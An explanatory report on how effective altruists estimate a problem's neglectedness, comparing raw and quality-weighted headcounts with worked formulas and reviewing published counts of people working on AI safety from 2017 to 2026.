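# Counting the effort already going into a problem: raw totals or totals weighted for quality

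## What a neglectedness estimate is and what it is used for

A neglectedness estimate is a figure for how much effort already goes into a problem, usually in people or in dollars a year. Donors and people choosing careers use it to judge where an extra dollar or worker would do the most good. Such estimates are common in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways of helping others. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts yearly spending on global health at about $300 billion and spending against factory farming at under $100 million, which makes factory farming more than a thousand times as neglected.

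A gap that wide remains under most definitions of what to include. Neglectedness is harder to estimate for small fields with unclear boundaries, such as AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement, lists under its entry *Neglectedness* a 2022 post on whether AI safety is still neglected and a 2023 post on what it would look like for that to change. Whether the field is neglected depends partly on who counts as working on the problem, and on whether a beginner, or a researcher whose topic only touches on the danger, counts as much as anyone else.

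### The three factors

80,000 Hours credits the grantmaker Coefficient Giving with the first version of the framework in which these counts appear. The framework splits the value of extra work into parts that people can estimate one at a time. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that would go away if the resources going into it doubled. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem gets now. Cooper (2017), in *Against neglectedness*, an essay critical of the whole approach, sets out the definitions as fractions:

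- scale = good done / % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

Multiplying them cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra person or dollar. Economists call that extra person or dollar the marginal unit, and the exercise is meant to find its value.

The percentage increase in work per extra person measures neglect because it reduces to one over the total work, as Cotton-Barratt (2016) explained in a talk on how to compare causes. If W units of work already go into a problem, a small addition dW is a proportional increase of dW/W, and dividing by dW leaves 1/W. Suppose that solving a problem is worth 1,000 units of good, that doubling the effort would solve a tenth of it, and that 100 people work on it. One more person is a 1% increase, solves about 0.1% of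 the problem and does about one unit of good. If 10,000 people worked on the problem and nothing else changed, one more person would do about a hundredth of a unit.

The formula is only approximate because it treats the first part of a doubling as no better than the last. A commenter on Cooper's essay illustrated the error with a village living on cash transfers. Each villager already receives $2,000, and another $1,000 would add 3 units of wellbeing. Multiplying the three factors gives only 2.5, because the formula averages over the whole doubling and the second $1,000 does less good than the first.

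Cooper's own, more basic objection is that the middle terms cancel and so add no information, and that one could as well multiply and divide by the number of dragons in a television series. The formula also fails for a problem that nobody works on, because any addition is an infinite percentage increase. Another commenter replied that the parts are useful because they are easier to estimate and compare than the whole, and that most people are adding a little to a field that already exists. The reply seems right, but someone still has to count the total in the third fraction and make the choices that counting involves.

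### Why effort already spent matters

People take the best opportunities first, so each addition of effort achieves less than the one before. This is called diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt compares doing good to mining a new goldfield, where the first people pick nuggets off the ground, later arrivals need shovels, and the large teams with heavy machinery that follow get less gold for each hour of work. Similarly, he says the first book on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) was "a pretty big deal compared to the 101st".

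80,000 Hours tells people choosing a career that one more doctor makes little difference in the United States, which already has over 850,000, while health in poor countries gets so much less attention that about $5,000 can save a life there. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and the Gates Foundation already pursue it vigorously, so the next donor is less likely to find an opportunity there.

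In an essay on what he calls the law of logarithmic returns, Cotton-Barratt argues that progress in an area with many different problems tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources invested. Each doubling of resources then produces roughly the same amount of progress, and the value of one more unit is inversely proportional to the total, which matches the 1/W in the formula. One of his examples is the number of new drugs approved in the United States, which has risen roughly linearly while spending on finding them grew exponentially, though he allows that other causes may have contributed. He expects the rule to fail early in a field's life, when returns are higher, and late, when they are lower.

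Many people doubt that a count can support strong conclusions. Cooper points to problems that bring benefits only once they are fully solved, such as eradicating a disease or inventing a vaccine, where the hard final hours of work are worth as much as the easy early ones. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, object that benefits often do not vary smoothly with the size of an intervention, and Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, challenges the assumption of diminishing returns itself. The forum's entry on neglectedness cites Saulius Šimčikas's 2020 argument that a cause can be too neglected, because starting work on a very new cause has setup costs.

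In *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, sbehmer (2018) raises the objection most relevant to counting, which is that a field may be empty because funders looked at it and saw little to do. Diminishing returns would guarantee a strong link between neglect and the value of additional work if money were spread across causes at random, but funders put at least some thought into their choices. 80,000 Hours partly accepts this objection. It treats neglect as a good sign only where others ignore a problem for bad reasons, though it thinks bad reasons are common. A low count is therefore weak evidence on its own of how much one more person could contribute, and is useful mainly for comparing problems that look alike in other ways.

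### Turning a count into a score

Because totals differ by factors of thousands, 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where a problem gains two points for each tenfold decrease in the total.

| Score | Direct spending a year | Full-time staff | Active supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $100,000 or less | 1 or fewer | 1,000 or fewer |
| 10 | $1 million | 10 | 10,000 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 | 100,000 |
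| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 | 10 million |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 0 | $100 billion | 1 million | 1 billion |

A field with 100 full-time staff, or $10 million a year, scores 8. If the columns give different scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lowest, because that column holds most of the resources. A field with $1 billion a year and 1,000 staff therefore scores 4. (80,000 Hours' own illustration gives a 4 to $10 billion, which does not match its table.) Unless somebody has searched thoroughly, 80,000 Hours also assumes that any problem gets at least $1 million a year, because even obscure problems usually have someone working on them.

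The scores for scale, solvability and neglectedness can then be added, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the factors. 80,000 Hours has reasonable confidence in a difference of four points or more between two problems, where four points is a factor of a hundred, and treats three or less as a close call. Halving a headcount because half the field seems to be of no use changes the neglectedness score by only 0.6 points.

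Where the boundary of the problem falls can matter more than that. "Combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health" because malaria is an especially promising part of the larger problem. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person could make a problem look better or worse by changing its boundary. At a minimum, scale and neglectedness have to refer to the same problem. Dividing the scale of all AI risk by the number of people working on one technical question is a mistake, whether or not the count is weighted for quality.

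### Direct and indirect effort

The spending in the table is direct, meaning it is intended to solve the problem. Indirect effort is aimed at something else but helps anyway. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing. Few institutes try to prevent its causes, and they receive little money, but broader biomedical research answers related questions and develops methods they can use. Most of the progress on ageing probably comes from this indirect work.

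80,000 Hours used to try to include such help, but in 2017 it announced that it would count only resources intended to solve the problem, because counting accidental help had "proved impractical". Leaving out that help makes ageing look more neglected than it is, but a lower solvability estimate corrects for this. Suppose 100 people work on ageing directly and the rest of biomedicine contributes as much as 900 more would. Doubling the number of direct workers would then raise the real total by only a tenth, so the estimate of how much of the problem a doubling would solve should be low. 80,000 Hours adds that a weighted measure of effort should give roughly the same answer, as long as the estimator uses it for both neglectedness and solvability.

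That rule is sensible but demanding, because whoever estimates solvability has to remember exactly which effort the headcount left out. 80,000 Hours says solvability is typically the hardest of the three factors to score.

### What people mean by "neglected"

Part of the trouble is that effective altruists use the word "neglected" in different ways. *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (Oesterheld, 2017) distinguishes three definitions. Calling a cause neglected can mean that extra resources would lead to more promising work, or that you care about the cause much more than the rest of society does. People also use the word simply to describe how many people or dollars the cause has.

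80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014) supports the definition by caring. It argues that someone who cares about an outcome K times as much as society does should expect, other things equal, about K times the impact from working on it. Suppose a person cares ten times as much as others about animal suffering. In a simple model, society spreads its spending until a dollar buys the same value, as society judges it, everywhere. If society would trade some basket of goods for ten units of relief for animals, the two cost the same. This person values one unit of relief as highly as the basket, so spending the basket's price on relief gets them ten times the value they place on the basket. The argument applies to opportunities that society almost takes up. It gives no such assurance about opportunities that society would never seriously consider, which may be arbitrarily bad.

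Oesterheld holds that only the definition of neglectedness based on promising work matters in itself. How much people care about a problem and how many people or dollars it receives are proxies, popular because they are easier to measure. A headcount can be used to estimate the value of adding one more person only if we know how steeply returns diminish in that field, and he argues that the curves of diminishing returns differ between fields in scale and shape.

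Others prefer a different term. Cotton-Barratt uses "uncrowdedness", because people sometimes call an area neglected when they mean that it deserves more resources. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, an unfinished post on the forum, proposes "crowdedness" for the amount of resources, because "neglected" ordinarily means improperly ignored. Advice to work on whatever people have improperly ignored is circular, because following it requires already knowing where more work is worthwhile. In the three-factor formula, "neglected" means only that an area is uncrowded.

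### One field, three totals

Even with the definition settled, people can be counted in several ways. Imagine a field of 100 people. Fifty work on an adjacent problem, and their results sometimes help. Thirty are beginners. Ten do work that makes the problem worse. The remaining ten are experienced and work directly on the problem. The size of the field could be put at 100, 10 or some other number, depending on how each group is counted.

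One answer is 100, the nominal count, which doesn't adjust for the quality of anyone's work. It is usually given in full-time equivalents, so two people working half time count as one. An outsider could check it from staff lists without judging anyone's work.

A second answer estimates how much work the field gets done by multiplying each person by a quality weight, which is how much their effort contributes compared with a stated reference, here one of the ten experienced people. If work on the adjacent problem bears on this one about a fifth as much, the fifty people doing it get a relevance weight of 0.2 and count as ten. If beginners get half as much done, the thirty beginners get an ability weight of 0.5 and count as fifteen. If the harmful ten count as zero, adding the ten experienced people gives an effective effort of 35. Somebody who thought the adjacent work useless would get 25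 from the same staff lists.

Counting harmful work as zero may overstate the useful effort going into a problem, because harmful work can undo other people's. Cooper noticed this difficulty in climate change, where some campaigners promote nuclear power and others fight it. Even if their efforts cancelled out perfectly, the usual definition would count both and treat the problem as less neglected. A net count subtracts harmful work, so if each of the ten harmful people undoes the work of one experienced person, the field has the equivalent of 25 experienced people.

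On 80,000 Hours' scale, the nominal count scores 8, the effective count 8.9 and the net count 9.2. These differences are well within what 80,000 Hours calls a close call. The change looks larger in the formula, where dividing by 25 instead of 100 makes the next unit of work worth four times as much. But the unit has also changed, from one more average member of the field to one more experienced person working on the problem itself.

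## When quality weights change the answer and when they cancel

Anyone who discounts the people already in a field for quality has to measure the newcomer on the same scale. The two discounts often cancel, and the plain headcount then gives the same answer as the weighted one.

### One more person in a weighted field

The derivation below is original to this report. It starts from Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, under which each doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress.

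Suppose N people work on a problem, and their average quality weight is q, measured against a reference worker whose weight is 1. Effective effort is

E = qN

and the progress it has produced is

V = s ln E

where ln is the natural logarithm and s sets how much good comes from a given proportional increase in effort. Doubling the effort adds s × ln 2, or about 0.69s, so s covers both scale and solvability.

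A newcomer of weight m raises effective effort from qN to qN + m. Progress rises by s × ln(1 + m/qN). Since ln(1 + x) is close to x when x is small, the newcomer adds about

s × (m/q) / N

The quality of the field appears only in the ratio m/q. If the newcomer is as good as the average, the ratio is 1 and the answer is s/N, the same as the nominal count gives, whether the average weight is 0.9 or 0.01. A field where everyone achieves little has more left to do, but an average newcomer will also achieve little, so the two effects cancel.

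Suppose a field has 1,100 people with an average weight of 0.1, so its effective effort is 110, and let s be 1,000 units of good. An average newcomer, with a weight of 0.1, adds 1,000 × 0.1/110, or about 0.91 units. The nominal count gives the same figure, 1,000/1,100. A reference worker, with a weight of 1, adds about 9.1 units. Dividing 1,000 by 110 without also weighting the newcomer is therefore right for a reference worker but gives a figure ten times too high for an average one.

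The average here is the mean, which can be far from typical. 80,000 Hours says the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. Suppose 90 people in a field of 100 each have a weight of 0.1 and the other ten each have a weight of 5. The mean is 0.59, so a newcomer who resembles the 90 adds about a sixth of what the nominal count implies. In a field this lopsided, the nominal count overstates what most newcomers would add.

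The 80,000 Hours framework already covers the ratio m/q with a separate score for personal fit, worth up to four points, or a factor of 100. To work out this score in more depth, it suggests that people estimate their percentile in the field and multiply by a factor for how much performance varies there. Anyone who does this should leave the headcount unweighted for skill. Otherwise, someone ten times as good as the average in the field of 1,100 would divide by 110 instead of 1,100, then multiply by ten for fit, and expect to add 91 units instead of 9.1.

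### Other return curves

The cancellation does not depend on the logarithm. What matters is the elasticity, the percentage increase in progress that comes from a 1% increase in effort. Call it ε. A newcomer increases effective effort by the fraction m/qN, so for any smooth curve (again, this is original working) the extra progress is about

ε × V × (m/q) / N

If progress grows with the square root of effort, ε is 0.5. If a field of 1,100 people has achieved 200 units of good so far, an average newcomer adds 0.5 × 200/1,100, or about 0.09 units, whatever the average weight is.

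This works only if the elasticity, ε, stays the same when the estimator changes the weights. That is reasonable when ε comes from the field's own record, because if quality has been steady, effective effort grew by 10% in any year that headcount did.

It is less reasonable to assume that quality weights cancel when the curve comes from other fields. Suppose experience in those fields suggests that progress speeds up once 500 competent people are at work. A nominal count of 1,100 puts the field well past that point, but an effective effort of 110 puts it well short. The weights matter because they move the field to a part of the curve with a different elasticity.

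Quality weights can even make joining look worse. *Replace Neglectedness* gives the example of resettling empty land after a partial collapse of civilisation. The first settler achieves nothing alone, because a population needs a minimum size to persist. If a thousand people have already settled there but most of them can't have children, one more may still be too few. Set-up costs, discussed in *A cause can be too neglected*, have a similar effect, and the post recommends considering how much a cause could achieve once someone has paid them.

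*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a 2025 draft, argues that the three-factor formula (importance, tractability and neglectedness) can handle all of this. Multiplying the factors applies the chain rule from calculus, which holds for a curve of any shape, so the formal version does not assume diminishing returns. The algebra is right, but neglectedness is still one divided by the total, as *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* notes, so any judgement about critical mass has to go into solvability. That post also found that the solvability scores 80,000 Hours gave to different problems were nearly constant. If so, such judgements had little influence on the final rankings.

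### Discounting one factor and forgetting the other

According to 80,000 Hours, a weighted measure gives roughly the same answer if the estimator uses it for both neglectedness and solvability. This follows from the same algebra. Solvability is the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve, which *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* says might be 10–100% where progress is easy and 1% where it is slow. An estimator who discounts the resources also changes what counts as doubling them.

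Suppose someone thinks 1,100 competent researchers would solve 10% of a problem. They notice that the field already has about 1,100 people, decide that most of the work is poor, and count those people as 110. If they then enter 10% as the share solved by doubling the field and 110 as its current size, they credit each competent newcomer with solving about 0.09% of the problem.

But adding 1,100 competent people to an effective effort of 110 would multiply it by eleven. Doubling it takes 110 people and, on the logarithmic curve, would solve about 2.9% of the problem (10% × ln 2/ln 11). Each newcomer would then solve about 0.026%, less than a third of the first answer. The mistake was to raise the neglectedness score because past work was poor without lowering the estimate of how much the next doubling would solve.

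Expectations may need to fall further, because whatever made past work poor may persist. If nobody in the field can tell which results are useful, the next thousand people probably won't be able to either, and their work will also get a low weight. An estimator who blames slow progress on the workers rather than the difficulty of the problem needs evidence that better workers would have done better.

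The rule is only approximate, as the ageing example shows. There, 100 people work on the problem directly and the rest of biomedicine contributes as much as 900 more. Doubling the direct workers raises the weighted total from 1,000 to 1,100 and adds about 0.095s, or 0.00095s per person. Doubling the weighted total adds 0.69s but takes 1,000 people, or 0.00069s each. The second figure is lower because it averages over many more added people, and later arrivals achieve less. The next person would add about 0.001s. This gap hardly matters in a framework that treats differences of less than a factor of a hundred as uncertain.

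### Comparing fields of different quality

Quality weights can change which of two fields looks better, and the result may depend on who is asking. In this hypothetical comparison, s is 1,000 in both fields.

| | People | Average weight | Effective effort | Average newcomer adds | Reference worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 1 unit | 10 units |
| Field B | 200 | 1 | 200 | 5 units | 5 units |

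A donor whose money would pay for average hires should choose Field B, which the nominal counts also favor. A reference worker should choose Field A, even though it has five times as many people, if they would work as well there as in Field B. If bad management or weak feedback in Field A would cut their output by more than half, they should choose Field B instead. The estimator therefore needs quality weights for the fields and an estimate of how good the newcomer would be in each.

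Quality also affects how much we can infer from other people's choices. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* models the impact of a cause as (P + u) ln r, where r is the resources it receives, P is how promising it looks to the person choosing, and u is whatever that person can't see. An extra dollar then does (P + u)/r of good. If other funders can see u, they will avoid causes where it is low.

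Someone who discounts a field heavily because the people in it chose their projects badly should worry less when those same people have passed over a neighbouring topic. If they choose badly, their absence is weak evidence that the topic is unpromising.

### Work that leaves the good opportunities untaken

The weight q has so far stood for two things: how much good a person's work does and how much of the available opportunity it uses up. The second causes diminishing returns. In Cotton-Barratt's goldfield, a crowd that digs in the wrong valley produces nothing, and so does a crowd that picks up all the nuggets and drops them in the river, but only the second crowd leaves no gold for the next person to find.

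The two can be separated by giving the people already in the field another average weight, d, for how far they use up the opportunities that a newcomer would take, compared with a reference worker. If s now describes the returns that reference workers would get, a newcomer adds about

s × m / (dN)

This calculation is also original to this report. If weak workers are merely slow, taking ten years to finish what a reference worker finishes in one, then d equals q and the earlier result still holds. But suppose the 1,100 people in the example run clumsy campaigns, and each uses up as much of politicians' patience as a good campaigner would. Then d is 1 although q is 0.1, and a reference worker who joins adds 0.91 units instead of 9.1. If d is close to zero, the same worker has the best opportunities almost to themselves, however many people already work on the problem.

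*There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* argues from examples of this last kind that people should count the effort going into a particular solution, not into a problem. It imagines a world where charities spend just as much on disease but use less effective methods, so that mass vaccination is neglected even though disease is not. It also notes that only a small part of the hundreds of millions of dollars spent each year on preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter goes to softening their effects, for example by finding foods that can be produced without sunlight. Similarly, Cooper observes in *Against neglectedness* that of 76 animal charities on Wikipedia's list for the United Kingdom, four seemed to focus on factory farming. A donor who counted all 76 would learn very little about how many opportunities remain in factory farming.

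One reply in the comments on *Against neglectedness* correctly points out that even people who choose at random use up good opportunities, because some will pick the best ones by chance. But they use them up slowly. If ten of 1,000 possible projects are excellent and 500 people each take a different project at random, about five of the excellent ones will be left, whereas none will be left if those people choose well. As another comment pointed out, the loss matters only to a newcomer who can choose better than chance.

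A more serious difficulty is deciding which work competes for the same opportunities. A commenter on *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* was applying for a job at a start-up that makes sensors out of molecules called aptamers. The company had almost no competitors among makers of aptamer sensors, but a great many among makers of laboratory tests. The commenter advised being a little suspicious of a neglected solution to a crowded problem, because others may have had a reason to leave it alone.

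The post shows how easily a count by solution can go wrong. It described preserving rainforests as an effective response to climate change that only a few organisations pursued. Another commenter replied that this was "very wrong empirically", because almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions. People who don't know a field well can easily assume that work they haven't heard of doesn't exist.

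Some work creates opportunities. Cooper notes that a field may need a lot of groundwork before anyone knows which projects are easy, and that the value of joining can rise while that work goes on. For such work d is negative even though the work is useful, unlike the negative quality weights that people give to harmful work.

A commenter on *Against neglectedness* who had worked on the 80,000 Hours framework suggested measuring effective resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function. This was meant to capture cases where new money arrives without enough people to spend it well, which makes an extra person more valuable.

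Putting that measure into the logarithmic rule gives a slightly different result. If F is funding and T is the number of people, V = ½s ln F + ½s ln T, and the next person adds about ½s/T regardless of funding. If returns diminish more slowly than logarithmically, extra funding makes the next person more valuable. In both cases, a large new grant is no reason for a worker to avoid a field. Yet the grant could lower the field's neglectedness score, because 80,000 Hours uses whichever of money, staff and supporters gives the lowest figure.

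### Counting one research agenda out of two

Counting only part of a field requires the same care. A research agenda is a line of research with its own explanation of how it would reduce the risk. Suppose 900 people work on Agenda A and 100 on Agenda B, and s for the whole problem is 1,000. With 1,000 people in the field, an average newcomer adds one unit.

Someone who favours Agenda B may decide to count only its 100 people and conclude that a newcomer to it adds 1,000/100, or ten units. This divides the scale of the whole problem by the headcount of one part. To match them, the scale has to be split as well:

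V = a ln 900 + b ln 100, where a + b = 1,000

One more person on Agenda B now adds b/100. If Agenda B accounts for a tenth of what the field can achieve, b is 100 and the newcomer adds one unit, the same as on Agenda A. If it accounts for half, the newcomer adds five units. The newcomer adds ten units only if Agenda A can achieve nothing. In general (this is also original working), an agenda's advantage over the field as a whole is its share of the achievable progress divided by its share of the people. A claim that Agenda B has a tenfold advantage therefore needs a separate argument that Agenda A can achieve nothing.

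An estimator who splits the field can keep the full stakes for Agenda B instead of shrinking the scale, as long as solvability refers to doubling Agenda B alone. This may seem more natural, since both agendas aim to prevent the same catastrophe. It also fits with the claim that importance carries over to everything done within a cause, which *I and T N are fundamentally different* defends. Each piece of AI safety work changes the probability of disaster by a different amount, but every change is multiplied by the same enormous stakes. If doubling the whole field would solve 10% of the problem and Agenda B accounts for a tenth of that, doubling Agenda B would solve 1%. Dividing 10% by 1,000 people gives 0.01% per person, as does dividing 1% by 100 people.

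Adding the two terms also assumes that progress on one agenda doesn't make the other less useful. If either could solve the problem alone, success on Agenda A would leave less for Agenda B to do, so some of the 900 would belong in Agenda B's count.

### Whether to count at all

Some people in effective altruism would avoid these difficulties by not using a total. They think anyone who can directly estimate the value of an extra person or dollar should do so, without working out the size of the whole problem or how many others are working on it. This approach doesn't require knowing the average quality of the field or assuming that returns diminish.

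In *Against neglectedness*, Cooper similarly argues that even a shallow look at what someone could do in a field is better evidence than how crowded it is. 80,000 Hours listed the US government's $8 billion a year in climate spending as an argument against working on climate change. Cooper objects that no entrepreneur would avoid an industry just because a lot of money had arrived. Returns should also fall more slowly in larger problems. Building a robust system of global governance would take far more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, so the easier tasks would take longer to run out.

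His main argument is that small numbers of people doing unusual things solve most problems, and that someone may have far more to offer one cause than another. He would therefore compare pairings of a person with a cause instead of causes on their own. In the terms used here, m varies so much that it may not be worth estimating N carefully.

80,000 Hours agrees that direct estimates are sensible where good data exist, as they often do in health. It made its framework for cases where direct estimates are extremely hard to produce. These include political advocacy, where circumstances keep changing, and original research, including much of AI safety, where nobody knows how long a discovery will take.

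A commenter on *Against neglectedness* offered two other defences. One was that in a crowded field somebody else would probably have done the same work anyway. Cooper answered that this depends on how many people the field has compared with how many it needs. A newcomer is harder to replace in a field with a third of the people it needs than in one with half, even if the first field has many more people. His answer is persuasive, but it requires knowing how much work a problem needs in total, which is harder to find out than how many people are working on it.

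The same commenter also thought many of Cooper's complaints would disappear if readers treated the percentages in the formula as elasticities, a point 80,000 Hours had already made about an early draft. Cooper replied that a new label doesn't fix the cancelling terms or the division by zero. He is right about the label, but a field's average quality drops out of the calculation because of the elasticity, so the elasticity is useful for deciding when a weighted count is worth making.

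*Replace Neglectedness* proposes "leverage" as the third factor, a term from William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Leverage here would mean the difference one more person makes, which doesn't have to fall as a field grows. This avoids assuming diminishing returns, but it only names the quantity people are trying to estimate and doesn't provide a way to estimate it.

Someone with a particular project in mind should estimate its value directly, and use the count mainly to check whether others would do the project anyway. Someone choosing between whole fields usually has little other evidence, so the raw count is a reasonable default. The exceptions are when they have reason to think they would be much better or worse than the average person already in the field, or that the people there are neglecting the best opportunities.

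## Making the raw count of people and money in AI safety

Nobody keeps a register of the people who work on AI safety. Most published totals come from listing organisations, guessing how many people at each one work on the problem, and adding up the guesses. The totals have risen from under 100 people in 2017 to between 1,100 and a few thousand, but part of the rise comes from longer lists and looser definitions.

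### From under 100 people to about 400

80,000 Hours put the field at under 100 people in 2017. In 2022 its co-founder Benjamin Todd still estimated 100, multiplying about ten groups by about ten researchers each. He later said the figure was off the top of his head and left out a year of growth.

Stephen McAleese made a more careful count that year. He defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly bad and permanent disaster, and he counted in full-time equivalents. For each organisation he gave a best guess and low and high bounds. He used staff pages where he could, and otherwise asked people who worked there, counted publication authors or looked at LinkedIn. His best guesses added up to 277 technical researchers and 86 others, mostly in governance and policy, which he rounded to 300 and 100.

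Eighty of the 277 didn't work at any organisation in McAleese's table. He found them by going through everyone who had posted in the previous six months on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, and removing those he had already counted. They included independent researchers, graduate students and people on training programmes. An earlier draft had counted the forum's authors as a single group, until a reader pointed out that several of the best-known ones worked at organisations in the table.

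McAleese's range for the number of technical researchers was 99 to 558. He got the top figure by adding up the high bounds for every organisation, so it would be right only if he had badly underestimated all of them. That could happen if his definition was too narrow, because the same mistake would affect every organisation's count. Separate mistakes in reading staff pages should partly cancel out, so the range would be too wide if those were the only mistakes.

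Benjamin Hilton made the next estimate, for 80,000 Hours, and explained it in January 2023 in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*. He counted only time spent directly on existential risk from AI. He left out people who were still training for such work, research on other harms even if it might also reduce this risk, and engineers who build systems that safety researchers happen to use. He made the estimate three times from different starting points.

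| Starting point | Technical | Governance and strategy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organisations | 196 | 151 |
| An earlier estimate by Gavin Leech | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese's 2022 count | 267 | 81 |
| Geometric mean of the three | 312 | 107 |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, and one high figure raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. The last row totals 419, which Hilton reported as about 400, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. Leech's figure for technical work is probably so much higher because it includes a proportion of academic computer science. How to treat academics therefore made more difference than the choice between the other two lists, which both came to just under 350.

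Hilton also estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles, such as support staff. He got this by comparing total staff with researchers at organisations where AI Watch had both numbers. The 90% interval ran from 2 to 2,357, so the estimate is very imprecise, but including those 800 people would triple the estimated size of the field.

A commenter on the estimate objected to the idea of working "directly" on existential risk. The commenter argued that many researchers do work that is technically indistinguishable from that of the people counted, and that there is little agreement about which work reduces the risk. This is a weakness in the estimate, because two people can run the same experiments and only one of them be counted, since they give different reasons for running them.

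The count took Hilton about two days. An earlier version had taken three or four hours and produced 300, and he doubted that further work would change anyone's decisions. He was probably right, since going from 300 to 400 lowers the neglectedness score on 80,000 Hours' scale by a quarter of a point. He also warned that the change, made in December 2022, reflected a better estimate rather than growth in the field. When the old 300 is compared with a later figure, as in 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, part of the difference comes from the change in method.

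### The 2025 count and the objections to it

McAleese repeated his count in September 2025 and found 620 people in technical work at 68 active organisations and 489 in non-technical work at 45, or about 1,100 in total. (A version he posted on LessWrong, a forum with many AI safety researchers, lists 604 technical and 500 non-technical.) He found the organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, and then visited their websites himself. He made what he called "an intuitive guess" of each one's headcount from team pages, LinkedIn and recent publications. For large companies, he judged how many people worked on safety full time from their research agendas and output.

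Readers who worked in the field suggested many corrections. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an academic research group, said that McAleese had counted "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". This left out many academics who work almost entirely on safety but don't call it that and don't belong to such an organisation. It also included some staff who work on other things, but the reader expected the omissions to matter more. McAleese agreed that his total was a proxy for the size of the field, and said he might add an "other" category for people outside the listed organisations.

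The same reader noticed that many Chinese groups were missing, including some with "AI safety" in their names. The reader also suggested that "responsible AI" programmes at American universities might belong, depending on the definition. McAleese replied that he had tried to find as many organisations as possible and asked for the names of any he had missed.

Other readers questioned how McAleese had counted staff at the companies building the most advanced AI. One didn't understand why the non-technical list included ten people at Google DeepMind but left out some other companies with governance teams. McAleese said he would add more. When asked why his technical numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so low, he said he had counted only full-time safety teams, and that staff who sometimes work on safety could add a lot to the real total.

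The estimates for individual organisations are much less stable than the totals:

| Organisation | McAleese, 2022 | McAleese, 2025 | What a reader said in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | 25 | 10 | About 18, according to a member |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 4 | 25 | Perhaps a quarter of the 25, according to a member |
| Google DeepMind, technical | 20 | 30 | 40 or more |

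The Leverhulme Centre, a research centre in Cambridge, appears to have grown sixfold in three years. If its member is right that only about a quarter of its staff work on the risks from very advanced AI, it had about six relevant people in 2025 and had hardly grown. McAleese said he had guessed what fraction of each non-technical organisation to count and might have guessed too high. The CHAI figure was too low. Someone at each centre could supply a better number in a sentence, which suggests that sending every organisation a short email would improve the count more than further searching.

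The count is also a poor guide to growth. In McAleese's data, technical staff grow by 21% a year, but he assumed that every organisation had always been its current size, so the data list 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it was founded. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people then, and McAleese accepted that his figure of about 50 was too high.

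Another reader noticed that McAleese's totals for past years kept rising as he found organisations he had missed, and suggested that the true 2025 figure might be 50–100% higher, or 930 to 1,240 technical staff. McAleese agreed that the longer list was one reason for the revisions. But he had also changed his 2022 assumption that organisations grew steadily from their founding, which raised the early figures even where he hadn't found anyone new. The undercount is probably real, but the revisions make it look larger than it is.

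The count of technical staff roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from 277 to 620, but the two counts don't cover the same groups. The 2022 figure includes 80 people from the Alignment Forum, and the 2025 list has no equivalent category. Without them, the count more than tripled, from 197 to 620. Some of that increase isn't growth, because several organisations on the 2025 list, such as EleutherAI, already existed in 2022 but weren't on the earlier list.

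### Estimates of a few thousand

80,000 Hours now thinks the field is larger than 1,100 people. Its *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* estimates that "a few thousand" people focus on the most important risks from AI, because the 2025 count covered only organisations that call their work AI safety. It gives no breakdown. It adds that not all of these people work on the danger of AI systems seeking power, so someone interested in that risk alone should use a smaller number.

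Todd goes a little further and says he is "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands" for misalignment alone (the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers didn't intend). He bases this on knowing the organisations, and also mentions newer, unpublished estimates that 80,000 Hours commissioned from a superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predictions. People who know a field well can often judge its size better than someone relying on a web search, but nobody else can check their judgement or find out who it includes.

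80,000 Hours compares its count of a few thousand people in AI safety with the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000–4,000 employees. One of McAleese's readers instead used the 690,900 full-time green jobs in the United Kingdom and the 16.2 million renewable energy jobs worldwide. Those totals include people who install solar panels. An equally broad count for AI would include everyone who makes AI products more reliable, and would be far higher than 1,100. The charity is a fairer comparison, although it is only one organisation in a very large field.

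The most detailed count made in 2026 covers only four companies. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they had working on safety. When they declined to say, she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to find out. It searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%. According to the column, which also appeared in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai interpreted safety generously. It included security and preventing harm to users' mental health, and it considered people on temporary fellowships and outsiders paid to find bugs.

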